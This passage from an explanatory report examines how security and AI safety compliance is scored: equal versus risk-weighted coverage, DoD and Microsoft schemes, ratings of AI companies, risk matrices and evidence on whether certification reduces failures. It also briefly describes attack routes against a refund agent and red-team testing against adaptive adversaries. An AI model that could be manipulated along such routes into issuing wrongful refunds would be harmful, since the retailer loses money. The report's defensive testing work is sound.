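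One of Delve's clients was LiteLLM, whose gateway software gives developers access to many AI models. Credential-stealing malware hit LiteLLM in 2026, and Simplify's *Delve Technologies*, a profile on a jobs site, notes that LiteLLM then left Delve for its competitor Vanta. These events don't show that LiteLLM's certification caused the breach or that a stricter audit would have prevented it. A company can pass a thorough SOC 2 audit and still suffer an attack, because the auditor gives an opinion on a defined set of controls and doesn't guarantee that all its software will stay free of malware.

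### The case for self-assessment

Hamamoto (2026), in *CSA STAR Level 1 Primer*, writes that start-ups often lack the budget or time for ISO 27001 certification, which requires an independent audit, but still need to show customers how they handle security. Hamamoto recommends starting with the Cloud Security Alliance's self-assessment for cloud services, which is free in principle. Hamamoto's firm works in this market, but the advice is reasonable because published answers at least give customers something specific to question.

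A company's own staff may also know things that an outsider would take months to find. The whistleblower in the MORSECORP case was the company's head of security, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* (2025). Companies waste that knowledge if someone with a sales target can overrule those staff.

Self-assessment works best when recording a "no" is useful to the person who records it. MORSECORP's consultant proposed 72 plans for closing gaps, and less than two years later an outside assessor gave the company the full 110 points. A company can draw up such a list itself if its main readers are the engineers who will do the repairs. The retailer could keep one for the refund agent, with a name and a date beside each answer. The list should also allow "don't know", because otherwise the manager would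 have to guess about the second route to the payment provider.

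## Equal counting and risk-weighted scores

Even when all the answers are accurate, a coverage percentage gives every requirement the same weight. Anyone who reads it as a measure of safety assumes that each requirement removes the same amount of risk and that doing well on some requirements makes up for failing others. Both assumptions can easily be false. Several organisations have tried weighted scores instead, but these have their own problems.

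### What equal counting assumes

Let ℓ be the expected monthly loss that a requirement prevents when a company meets it. If these losses simply add up, then

share of risk removed = (sum of ℓ over the met requirements) ÷ (sum of ℓ over all the requirements)

This always equals the coverage percentage only if ℓ is the same for every requirement.

Suppose ten requirements would together save the retailer $10,000 a month. The approval step accounts for $6,000 of that, and the other nine share the remaining $4,000 equally.

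| What the retailer meets | Coverage | Loss that remains each month |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the approval step | 90% | $6,000 |
| Everything except one of the others | 90% | $444 |
| The approval step and four others | 50% | $2,222 |

The first two rows have the same coverage, but the remaining loss is more than 13 times as large in the first as in the second. The retailer would also lose much less at 50% coverage with the approval step than at 90% without it.

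Attackers make this worse because they can choose which gap to use. Suppose a retailer faces 2,000 fraudulent refund attempts a month, spread evenly over ten routes, and it closes nine routes completely but leaves one wide open. At first 200 attempts succeed, which costs $16,000 at $80 each. If the fraudsters all find and switch to the open route, 2,000 attempts succeed and the loss rises to $160,000, the same as if the retailer had closed nothing. Some would probably give up or never find the gap, so the real loss would lie in between. Accidental failures don't shift to the remaining gap, so equal counting is less misleading for an agent that fails only by mistake.

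### Averages and weakest links

A coverage percentage is an average in which each requirement scores 0 or 1. Averages allow full compensation, meaning that a high score can offset a low one. The minimum allows no compensation, and the geometric mean allows some. The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product.

Here are three versions of the refund agent, with the share of attacks each one stops on four separate routes.

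| | Deceptive message | Stolen staff account | Forged order | Tampered payment tool | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 70% | 52% | 10% |
| Version B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Version C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17.5% | 17% | 10% |

If attackers spread their attempts evenly, the average equals the share of attacks stopped, and versions A and B are equally good. If they all find and use the weakest route, version A stops only 10% of attacks and version B is far better.

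The minimum is the same for versions A and C, so a retailer that improved three routes from 20% to 90% would get no credit for the work. The geometric mean rewards that work and still penalises version A for its gap, but the resulting 52% isn't the share of any real set of attacks. The geometric mean is also useless for yes/no marks, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

Taking the minimum score across a long checklist would also be too harsh. A missing approval log makes an investigation harder but doesn't let anyone take money. The minimum suits a short list of requirements where one failure is enough to cause serious harm, and a weighted total can cover the rest.

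### How the US defence department scores 110 requirements

The score in the MORSECORP case comes from a method that the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2020) published for the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. A contractor starts at 110 and loses points for each unmet requirement, with more points lost for gaps likely to have a greater effect.

| Points lost | Effect of the gap | One of the department's examples | Number of requirements |
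|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Significant exploitation of the network or theft of data | No limit on who can use the system | 44 |
| 3 | Specific and confined | Unencrypted data on a mobile device | 14 |
| 1 | Limited or indirect | Reuse of old user identifiers | 51 |

The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because the department won't produce a score without one. The lowest possible score is therefore 110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = −203.

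A contractor with ten unmet requirements has 91% coverage. Its score is 100 if each gap is worth one point, and 60 if each is worth five. A contractor with 50 one-point gaps also scores 60, but its coverage is only 55%. Anyone who wants to know the number of gaps therefore still needs the count.

The deductions are also fixed and added together, so the score can't reflect that some controls work only if another one does. DoD justifies its deduction for failing to limit access to authorised users by explaining that this failure "renders all the other Access Control requirements ineffective". Yet a contractor with only that gap loses 5 points and scores 105. If DoD treated all 22 access-control requirements as unmet, the contractor would lose 54 points and score 56.

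The department gives partial credit for only two requirements, two-step login and encryption. A contractor that has rolled out two-step login to 75% of its users generally hasn't met the requirement, but it loses 3 points instead of 5 if all remote and privileged users have it. Under the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a requirement that doesn't apply counts as met, so the contractor's decision about what belongs to the system can still change the score.

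CMMC is the certification programme that now uses these scores. A contractor with gaps can get a conditional certificate at Level 2, the level that covers the 110 requirements, but eCFR sets conditions that extra points elsewhere can't offset:

- The score must be at least 80% of the maximum, which is 88.
- Each open requirement must be worth only one point, except that a contractor may be using encryption the government hasn't validated.
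- Six named requirements can't be open at all, including the security plan and escorting visitors.

The contractor must then close the gaps within 180 days or lose the certificate.

Under these rules, a contractor with 22 permitted one-point gaps has 80% coverage and qualifies, while a contractor whose only gap is worth five points has 99% coverage and doesn't. An equal count would rank the second contractor above the first.

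At Level 3, the highest level, the programme again counts requirements equally, giving one point for each additional requirement. According to eCFR, this is because a contractor must already have met every Level 2 requirement. Equal weights do less damage here because the worst gaps should be closed before the counting starts. Even so, seven named Level 3 requirements can't be left open.

### Points in Microsoft Purview

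Microsoft uses a simpler rule in Purview Compliance Manager, a tool that tracks an organisation's progress against standards and regulations. The points for completing an action depend on the action's type.

| | Mandatory | Discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative | 27 | 9 |
| Detective | 3 | 1 |
| Corrective | 3 | 1 |

People can't bypass a mandatory action, such as a password rule that the system enforces. A discretionary action, such as locking a computer when leaving it, depends on people following a policy. Under this scoring rule, an approval step that the software enforces would earn the retailer 27 points, compared with 9 for a written instruction to check large refunds and 3 for the activity log.

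The order makes sense because stopping a wrongful refund is usually better than discovering it later, and an enforced rule is harder to ignore than a request. But the points don't depend on what the action protects. Encrypting a list of shop opening hours would earn as many points as encrypting customers' card numbers. A switch that stops the agent would earn only 3 points as a corrective action, although it might be the most useful control when the agent fails in a way nobody anticipated.

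The overall score also includes actions that Microsoft takes, each counted once. Suppose Microsoft's actions earn 600 points out of 1,000 and the retailer has earned 100 of the other 400. The overall score is 70%, but the retailer has earned only 25% of the points it is responsible for. Including Microsoft's work is reasonable for judging whether the whole service meets a standard, but the 25% figure is more useful to a buyer who wants to know how careful the retailer is.

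Purview prevents some double counting by awarding points for an organisation-wide technical setting only once, however many assessments include it. Other actions can earn points again, so a 10-point action that appears in two assessments can earn 20 points. A company could therefore raise its total by adding an assessment that reuses its existing policies.

For some cloud services, the tool also averages percentages from groups of different sizes. In Microsoft's example, one subscription has a single resource, which is incomplete, and another has two resources, one of which is complete. Their scores of 0% and 50% average to 25%, although a third of the resources are complete. The distortion would be much larger if the first subscription's only resource were complete and the second had 99 resources, all incomplete. The score would then be 50%, with 1% of the resources complete.

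Microsoft warns that the tool's recommendations don't guarantee compliance and that customers must check whether their controls are effective.

### Ratings of AI companies

Three public ratings of AI companies set weights in different ways. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates developers' safety frameworks, which are their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates what developers disclose about their models and business. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, asks a panel of experts to grade safety practices more broadly.

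| Rating | Number of items | How the weights work | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 65 criteria | Published weights; four equal dimensions | 8% and 34% |
| Transparency Index, 2025 | 100 indicators | One point each | 14 and 95 out of 100 |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 37 indicators | Panel's discretion; six equal domains | 0.33 and 2.66, where an A is 4.0 |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, for SaferAI) scored 12 companies' frameworks. Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means no mention and 100% means the highest possible standard. The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better without inventing anything new. The criteria come largely from older industries such as nuclear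 power and aviation, and the researchers describe them as aspirational, so a score of 18% doesn't mean a company controls 18% of its risk.

When a company can reach the same objective in two ways, such as testing a model rigorously itself or hiring outsiders to do so, SaferAI can also use the higher score instead of averaging the two. This is sensible because either method is enough to meet the objective, so a high score on one should be able to make up for a low score on the other.

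*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average company scored about 41. Equal points give more weight to topics with more indicators. The index has 12 indicators on how companies acquire data and 3 on how they process it, so acquisition counts four times as much. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so effort also affects the score.

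Equal points suit this index better than they suit a measure of security, because an attacker can't use a missing disclosure about energy use to steal money. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to score "comprehensive transparency", and a broad sum fits that purpose. Because indexes have limitations, it also promised to be fully open about how it chose, weighted and scored the indicators. This is a good argument for simple weights, since a reader who cares only about training data can add up those indicators alone.

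The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on judgement instead. Seven experts read the evidence on nine companies and graded each company in each domain they reviewed. They could emphasise the indicators they thought most critical. For each company, the institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain results.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. It received a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for extreme risks from future systems. The average lets the B+ offset the D+, though publishing a model's instructions doesn't help anyone control a more dangerous model. If the institute graded each company by its weakest domain instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie for first at D+. Equal domain weights do favour existential safety in one respect. It has 4 indicators and information sharing has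 10, so if a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator.

None of these ratings measures how safe a model is. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework contains a commitment, and they note that a company could score well with danger thresholds set too high to be useful. A company might also break its commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document after committing to share evaluation results. The Transparency Index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by openly describing a dangerous model.

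The AI Safety Index comes closest, because its domain on current harms includes four sets of model tests and a record of serious incidents. But the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, relies mostly on public documents and can't independently verify companies' claims. By contrast, RiskRubric, which the Cloud Security Alliance launched in September 2025, rates models partly by running automated attacks on them. It still combines six qualities, including privacy and reliability, into one score out of 100, so buyers should look at the six results separately.

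### Objections to risk weights

A weighted score improves on an equal count only if the weights roughly match the harm that each unmet requirement could cause, and somebody usually has to guess them. DoD gives reasons for placing requirements in its three classes, but it doesn't derive the ratio of 5 to 1 from recorded losses, and the same reasons would also fit a ratio of 50 to 1.

Many schemes start from ranks, such as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high. Ranks show order but not distance, so multiplying or averaging them can give the wrong answer. Suppose the retailer ranks a monthly probability of 1–10% as 2 and anything higher as 3, ranks a loss of $10,000–$100,000 as 2, and then multiplies the two ranks.

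| Risk | Monthly probability | Loss | Product of ranks | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a batch of refunds twice | 11% | $11,000 | 3 × 2 = 6 | $1,210 |
| Somebody tampers with the payment tool | 9% | $99,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | $8,910 |

The duplicate refunds get the higher rating, though the expected loss from a tampered tool is about seven times as large.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyses this problem mathematically for risk matrices, the common grids that rate hazards by frequency and severity. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%. When rare events tend to be the most severe, the ratings can lead to decisions that are worse than random. AI risks may well have this pattern, with many small errors and a few possible disasters.

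The practical damage may be smaller than the theory suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested the argument on real data about infections from blood transfusions and confirmed the problem, but found its practical scope limited in that case.

Scores for AI systems have a similar problem. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates the same attacks on language-model applications under two established methods. Under OWASP's risk rating, one attack scores 33.1 and counts as medium, while another scores 32.1 and counts as high. The second is rated high because its impact is 6.8, above the threshold of 6 for high impact, while the first attack's impact is 5.8. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, rates the second attack higher, at 7.4 against 5.9.

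OWASP is also developing AIVSS, a severity score meant for AI agents. *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, used version 0.5. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) gives the formula as

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) ÷ 2 × 0.97

Here AARS is a score out of 10 for features of agents that amplify risk, such as autonomy. The factor 0.97 applies because the threats had been demonstrated but not seen in real attacks. In one case a CVSS score of 8.9 became an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies an AARS of about 4.1. The factors that were supposed to amplify the risk lowered the score, because the formula averages them with the original severity. AARS would have to exceed about 9.4 for the AIVSS score to be higher than the CVSS score.

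*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced a newer version in March. In the announcement, OWASP describes an "amplification formulation" and includes a statistical caveat about treating ranks as if they were evenly spaced measurements. Readers should therefore check which version produced each AIVSS score before comparing two scores.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends using probabilities and amounts of money instead of ranks. The retailer can do this for ordinary refund fraud, because it has thousands of attempts to count. Rare harms are much harder to estimate. Suppose a failure would cost $1 million and hasn't happened in 36 months of use. If conditions stay the same, that record is compatible with a monthly probability of up to about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. The expected loss could be anywhere from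 almost nothing to about $80,000 a month, and the higher figure could outweigh every other item on the list.

Even leading developers publish little that would narrow such a range. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies published probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios, and that all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

People can also manipulate weights. In the example with ten requirements, a retailer without the approval step has a weighted score of 40%. If a manager lowers the step's weight from 60% to 20%, the score rises to 80%, even though the agent hasn't changed. An equal count prevents that adjustment, but the manager could still change the score by splitting or merging requirements.

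### Checking whether the weights matter

Publishing the weights and trying others addresses much of this uncertainty. SaferAI's results are a good test case because the top two companies are only one point apart, so different weights might change their order.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
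| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| **Average with equal weights** | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| **Governance 10%, the others 30% each** | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| **Geometric mean** | 32.4% | 33.0% |
| **Minimum** | 21% | 28% |

Anthropic leads only in the first of the four summaries. SaferAI gives governance 25% of the total weight. If that fell below about 19% and the other three dimensions kept equal weights, the order would reverse. Nobody has shown that either figure is correct, so the ranking of these two frameworks depends mostly on an opinion about how much governance should count. The scores also describe a framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

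Other results depend much less on the weights. OpenAI scores higher than nine of the other companies on all four dimensions, so no choice of weights between the dimensions could put any of those nine ahead of it. Only Anthropic and G42, a company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, beat OpenAI on any dimension. A reader can accept that OpenAI ranks above Cohere without accepting SaferAI's weights, but would still have to accept its scores and choice of criteria.

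Readers need the separate scores to do this kind of check. SaferAI publishes them with its weights and reasons. The Future of Life Institute publishes the domain grades, so readers can reweight the domains, but it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much a result depended on one reviewer's priorities. However, the panel can respond to evidence that a fixed formula would miss.

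Sometimes it is better not to combine scores. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 add-ons that give AI agents new skills. They rated malicious intent separately from exposure, which depends on what an add-on would let an agent do. About one in twenty add-ons appeared malicious or suspicious, while about a quarter carried serious exposure. A combined score could give the same middling score to a malicious add-on with little access and a benign one with access to everything, even though the user should reject the first and might keep the second with restricted access.

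The retailer can use ranges in the same way when it decides what to fix next. Suppose it estimates that vetting the payment tool would prevent between $2,000 and $20,000 of losses a month, and that a stop switch would prevent between $500 and $1,500. The ranges are wide, but they don't overlap, so if the two jobs cost about the same, the retailer should vet the tool first. If the top of the switch's range were $5,000, the order would be uncertain, so the retailer would have a reason to spend time on better estimates.

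## Whether higher coverage goes with fewer failures

Better weights would not show whether companies that meet more requirements suffer fewer failures. Most of the evidence on that question comes from ordinary computer security, where records of certificates and insurance claims go back far enough to compare, and there is much less for AI systems. Companies with certain security controls make fewer claims, but nobody knows how much of the difference the controls cause.

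### Gaps in the standards themselves

A company can meet every requirement and still be exposed if the requirements have gaps. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for gaps in three US standards, which protect federal tax information, payment-card data and the electric grid. They read each standard line by line, assumed that an organisation followed it to the letter, and recorded anything that would leave the organisation insecure. They found 148 problems.

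The tax standard, for example, covered how to restore a system from backups after an attack but didn't require anyone to check the backups first, so technicians could reinstall whatever the attacker had left behind. It also required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down near their desks, so a fully compliant agency could be less secure on that point than one that ignored the rule.

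Four compliance experts judged 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. Confirming a problem meant they had seen it or its effects in a real organisation. Stevens and colleagues gave priority to the most serious problems, so the 73% confirmation rate doesn't apply to the other 99. Two of the experts worked for New York City and could inspect their own network, where extra controls already blocked some of the problems. For instance, security staff got an alert whenever a new device joined the network, although the standard didn't require this. An audit of a document therefore shows which problems could occur, but not how often they do.

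*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies much the same method to three documents about AI: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator. Five researchers recorded 136 concerns, 78 of them in NIST's framework. One is that NIST uses "acceptable limits" without defining it. The researchers rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then checked a subset, and the researchers kept a concern if at least three experts agreed with it.

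According to the abstract, NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. That sounds as though NIST deals with about 31% of the risks of AI, but the formula measures something else:

gap percentage = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns recorded

The total includes only the flaws that the researchers found in NIST's text, so the percentage can't show what share of AI risks NIST addresses. A document whose only flaw was rated high would score 100%, while one with 50 flaws rated high and 50 trivial ones would score 50%.

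The paper also gives conflicting values for NIST. The 69.23% corresponds to 54 of the 78 concerns, but the discussion section gives 56.41%, which corresponds to 44. The section on NIST lists 19 extremely high and 30 high concerns, which would be 49 of 78, or 63%. One table swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI.

The list of concerns is more useful than the percentage, because someone revising the framework could work through it. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern (0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement doesn't show that the flaws cause harm. The incidents that illustrate the NIST concerns, such as the 2015 data breach at the insurer Anthem, all happened before NIST released the framework in 2023, so they can't show that organisations following it came to harm. The researchers also accept that the EU and UK documents were meant to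 protect rights and promote trustworthy AI, with security as a secondary aim.

### Certified shops that failed the standard

Auditors certified that the retailer Target met the payment-card standard in September 2013, and two months later a breach exposed 40 million cards. Like the malware attack on LiteLLM, this is a single case and can't show whether certified companies do better or worse than others. A larger test is possible because online shops that take cards must pass regular security scans.

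Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built a test shop with 35 deliberate flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They hired six scanning services, fixed only what each service insisted on, and then asked for a certificate. All six services certified the shop. The strictest had found 21 flaws and left seven in place, although the payment-card rules require a shop to fix all seven. The most lenient, which wasn't on the industry's approved list, left 25. All six noticed that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, but only two required a fix.

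In 2019 they also ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one must-fix violation on 86% of them. The most common, on 63% of sites, was loading scripts from other companies without checking whether anyone had altered them. The 86% figure depends heavily on the test for this violation. Without that test, between 43% and 66% of the sites would still have had a violation, based on the published counts.

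Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of these sites held certificates, because banks require them, but couldn't confirm this for each site. They also measured violations rather than thefts. Still, if shops get certificates without meeting the requirements, any study comparing certified with uncertified shops is partly comparing shops with the same flaws. That would make the standard look less effective than it would be if certified shops met it.

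Certificates also become outdated as new vulnerabilities are found. In *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026), the researcher Mariia Bakhtina reports that about six in ten vulnerabilities matched to certified products, excluding smartcards, became public after certification. A buyer therefore needs to know what has happened since the certificate was issued. The figure doesn't show that certified products are worse than others, since researchers keep finding flaws in all kinds of software.

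### Code written with and without requirements

Requirements can help before anybody counts them, because they tell the person or program doing the work what to do. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested this on AI models that write code. The models received either the task alone or the task plus security requirements that software had selected for it, without seeing the tests. Farinha used two public benchmarks, one with short Python tasks and one with complete web applications.

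| | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **59 Python tasks** | | |
| Passed every security test | 26 (44%) | 46 (78%) |
| Passed every security and functional test | 12 (20%) | 18 (31%) |
| **28 web applications** | | |
| Worked correctly | 26 | 21 |
| Worked correctly and resisted every attack | 17 | 18 |
| Share of working applications that resisted every attack | 65% | 86% |

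The improvement in the first row is large and very unlikely to be chance. A language model judged those tests, though, and in two tasks it passed code that hadn't run. The web applications faced real attacks, but the rate rose from 65% to 86% mostly because fewer applications worked. Only one more application both worked and resisted attack. In a comparison that ignored whether the applications worked, four were insecure only without the requirements and none were insecure only with them. This also suggests that the requirements helped, but it could be chance.

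Some applications failed because they were stricter than the tests expected. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test logged in with a five-character password. Farinha's main measure, chosen in advance, was code that was both secure and functional, and neither benchmark showed a statistically clear improvement in it.

The requirements also led the model to add controls that the benchmark doesn't test. Of the 28 web applications, 16 limited how many requests or resources a user could consume, and five locked an account after repeated failed logins. None of the applications written without the requirements did either of these things. These controls may well be valuable, but Farinha found them by searching the text of the code, which shows only that they exist. Because the benchmark doesn't test them, its results can't show whether they work or prevent harm.

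A gap in the list of requirements also mattered. In one scenario, the model received 41 requirements, but none covered text patterns that take a program a very long time to process. The application failed an attack of that kind, but passed when a different prompt named the weakness.

Farinha wrote the manual that supplied the requirements, and no outside experts have reviewed its content. Each experiment used one model and one attempt per task. The experiments also compared having a list with not having one, so they don't show that meeting 90% of a list is safer than meeting 80%. Farinha proposes that benchmarks report coverage, the percentage of applicable requirements that the code satisfies. Researchers could then check whether coverage predicts successful attacks.

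### Fewer insurance claims

The strongest evidence for checklists comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme with five groups of basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and software updates. For the basic certificate, a company completes a self-assessment that a certification body checks. The "Plus" certificate adds independent testing.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, cites data showing that, in 2022, organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2022) gave a figure of 60% for small and medium-sized firms, and a minister quoted 92% on the scheme's tenth anniversary. The figures may cover different firms and periods, so the rise from 60% to 92% doesn't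 show that the scheme became more effective.

Even the lowest of these is a big difference, and insurance claims are a good outcome to study because they record real losses rather than opinions. But the claims data can't prove that the scheme improves security, because firms weren't assigned certificates at random, although the minister claimed in a UK government speech that the government could now "prove" it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate.

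Selection alone could produce a large difference in claims. Suppose that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified firms are, then 1.9% of certified firms and 9.1% of uncertified firms make a claim, so certified firms are 79% less likely to make one.

Pye Tait Consulting's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders gives some reason to suspect selection. Most thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, and 76% had taken further measures beyond the scheme. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) also describes organisations adding their own measures to fill gaps in US compliance programmes. Those extra measures could explain some of the difference in claims.

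However, 35% of the holders got certified mainly because government contracts required it, so their certification is weaker evidence of unusual care. The controls could also plausibly prevent attacks, since Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. The scheme probably prevents some losses, but how many is unclear.

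Studying firms that were required to get certified reduces the selection problem, because careful firms can't select themselves. The wealth manager St James's Place required its partner firms to get the Plus certificate, and NCSC reports around 80% fewer incidents. But without a comparison group, nobody can tell how far incidents would have fallen anyway. A stronger study would compare firms whose contracts began to require the certificate with similar firms whose contracts didn't, before and after the change.

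### Which answers predict claims

Insurers can also check whether individual answers on a questionnaire predict claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matches companies' self-assessments with US claims data from November 2020 to November 2021, including notices of events that caused no insured loss. For each question, the insurance broker calculated

ratio = probability of a claim after answering no ÷ probability of a claim after answering yes

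A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to have a claim.

| What the company says it does | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Enforces secure settings automatically | 5.58 |
| Uses a dedicated tool to manage administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 |
| Aims to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Sends staff test phishing messages at least once a year | 1.76 |
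| Requires two-step login for all remote access | 1.25 |
| Requires two-step login for all administrator access | 0.85 |
| Requires two-step login for its most sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |

These results support using questionnaires, because self-reported answers were correlated with later losses. They are also evidence against weighting all controls equally, because the chance of a claim was much higher when some controls were missing than when others were.

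The ratios still don't measure what each control prevents. Marsh McLennan examined each control separately, although companies that have one often have others. 96% of companies said they enforced settings automatically, so the ratio of 5.58 depends on the few that said no, and those companies may have had many other weaknesses.

The last two ratios are below 1, so companies with those controls had slightly more claims. Two-step login is unlikely to cause attacks. Companies with more to steal may be more likely both to adopt it and to attract attackers, or the difference may be chance. Companies that answered yes to all three questions about two-step login did better, with a ratio of 1.44, so it seems to help more when a company uses it everywhere rather than only in some places.

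A later study, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control*, reports that organisations that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event. A response plan mainly helps after a breach has begun, so part of this link probably exists because well-run companies do many things well. Rehearsals could also help directly if they reveal weaknesses that staff then fix.

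Differences in detection can bias the figures in the opposite direction. Suppose one company suffers 10 intrusions a year and notices nine, while another suffers 20 and notices five. The better-defended company reports almost twice as many incidents. Insurance claims are less affected by this than incident reports, because a company usually notices a large loss, but stolen data can go unnoticed for a long time.

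### No measured link for AI systems

None of these studies links the coverage percentages of AI systems to their later incidents. The insurance results are about ordinary security controls, and only some of those would help the retailer's refund agent. Secure settings and prompt updates protect the computers it runs on, but they don't stop a customer from talking the agent into a refund. They also do little to prevent failures that involve no attacker, such as the agent misreading an order.

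To establish whether higher coverage goes with fewer failures, a study would need to measure each system's coverage with the same list and marking rules, then follow all the systems for a fixed period, including those that never fail. A registry of incidents isn't enough because it leaves out systems that had none. Researchers would also need to account for how many people use each system, what it is allowed to do, and how closely its owner looks for failures. Otherwise, a refund agent that handles a million requests might look worse than a little-used chatbot with weaker controls.

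The study would also have to be large. If 2% of systems with low coverage and 1% of those with high coverage had a serious incident each year, researchers would need about 2,300 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Insurers that already collect questionnaires and claims could probably run such a study most easily, provided they start asking about AI systems separately.

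## Assurance built on evidence that controls work

Nobody has measured whether AI systems with higher coverage fail less often, so a buyer can't infer much about the refund agent's safety from its coverage percentage. The buyer can instead ask how the retailer knows that its controls work. Answering that question takes more effort than ticking a list, and an outside assessor's answer depends heavily on what the company lets the assessor see and publish.

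### Five levels of evidence for one requirement

The retailer could offer a buyer any of the following as evidence that a person approves each refund.

| Evidence | What the retailer can show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A page stating that staff approve every refund | Nobody has built the queue |
| Implemented control | A working queue in the software | Some refunds go around it |
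| Logs of operation | A month of approvals with names and times | Staff approve nearly everything within four seconds |
| Test of effectiveness | Staff stopped 34 of 40 planted refunds that nobody owed | The planted requests were crude |
| Independent test against an adaptive adversary | Staff stopped 22 of 40 requests from outsiders who changed their approach after each failure | A later attacker does better |

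The share of bad refunds that staff stop falls from 85% to 55% between the last two rows, though the queue is the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than they do. The testers also work separately from the people who built the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

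A strong test doesn't replace the weaker kinds of evidence. The outsiders might attack a copy of the system in which every refund enters the queue, while the live agent still has the second route to the payment provider that an engineer gave it. Their test would miss that route, but comparing the approval log with the provider's records would reveal it.

Suppose the retailer has since given the agent long-term memory, so all 20 requirements on its list now apply, and the retailer marks 18 as satisfied. That coverage depends on the weakest evidence the retailer accepts.

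| Weakest evidence accepted | Requirements that qualify | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 18 | 90% |
| Implemented control | 16 | 80% |
| Logs of operation | 12 | 60% |
| Passed test of effectiveness | 7 | 35% |
| Passed independent test against an adaptive adversary | 2 | 10% |

The 10% isn't the true coverage either. Of the 18 controls, perhaps seven passed a test, two failed and nine were never tested, and some of those nine may work well. Other requirements, such as naming an owner for the agent, involve no adversary, so they can't reach the last row. The retailer would tell a buyer more by listing the strongest evidence for each requirement and showing failures and untested controls separately.

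In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes a readiness index for AI agents that never treats such gaps in evidence as satisfied requirements. If evidence for a required part of the index is missing, the score stays below the level needed for release until somebody supplies it. A critical safety failure also keeps the score below that level. Bousetouane works for the company behind the index and checked it against that company's own tests, so the results don't show that the index predicts failures in real use. The rule on missing evidence is still sensible, because it removes the advantage of not gathering evidence.

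### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One for the refund agent might go like this:

1. **Claim.** Until the end of March, wrongful refunds will cost less than $5,000 a month.
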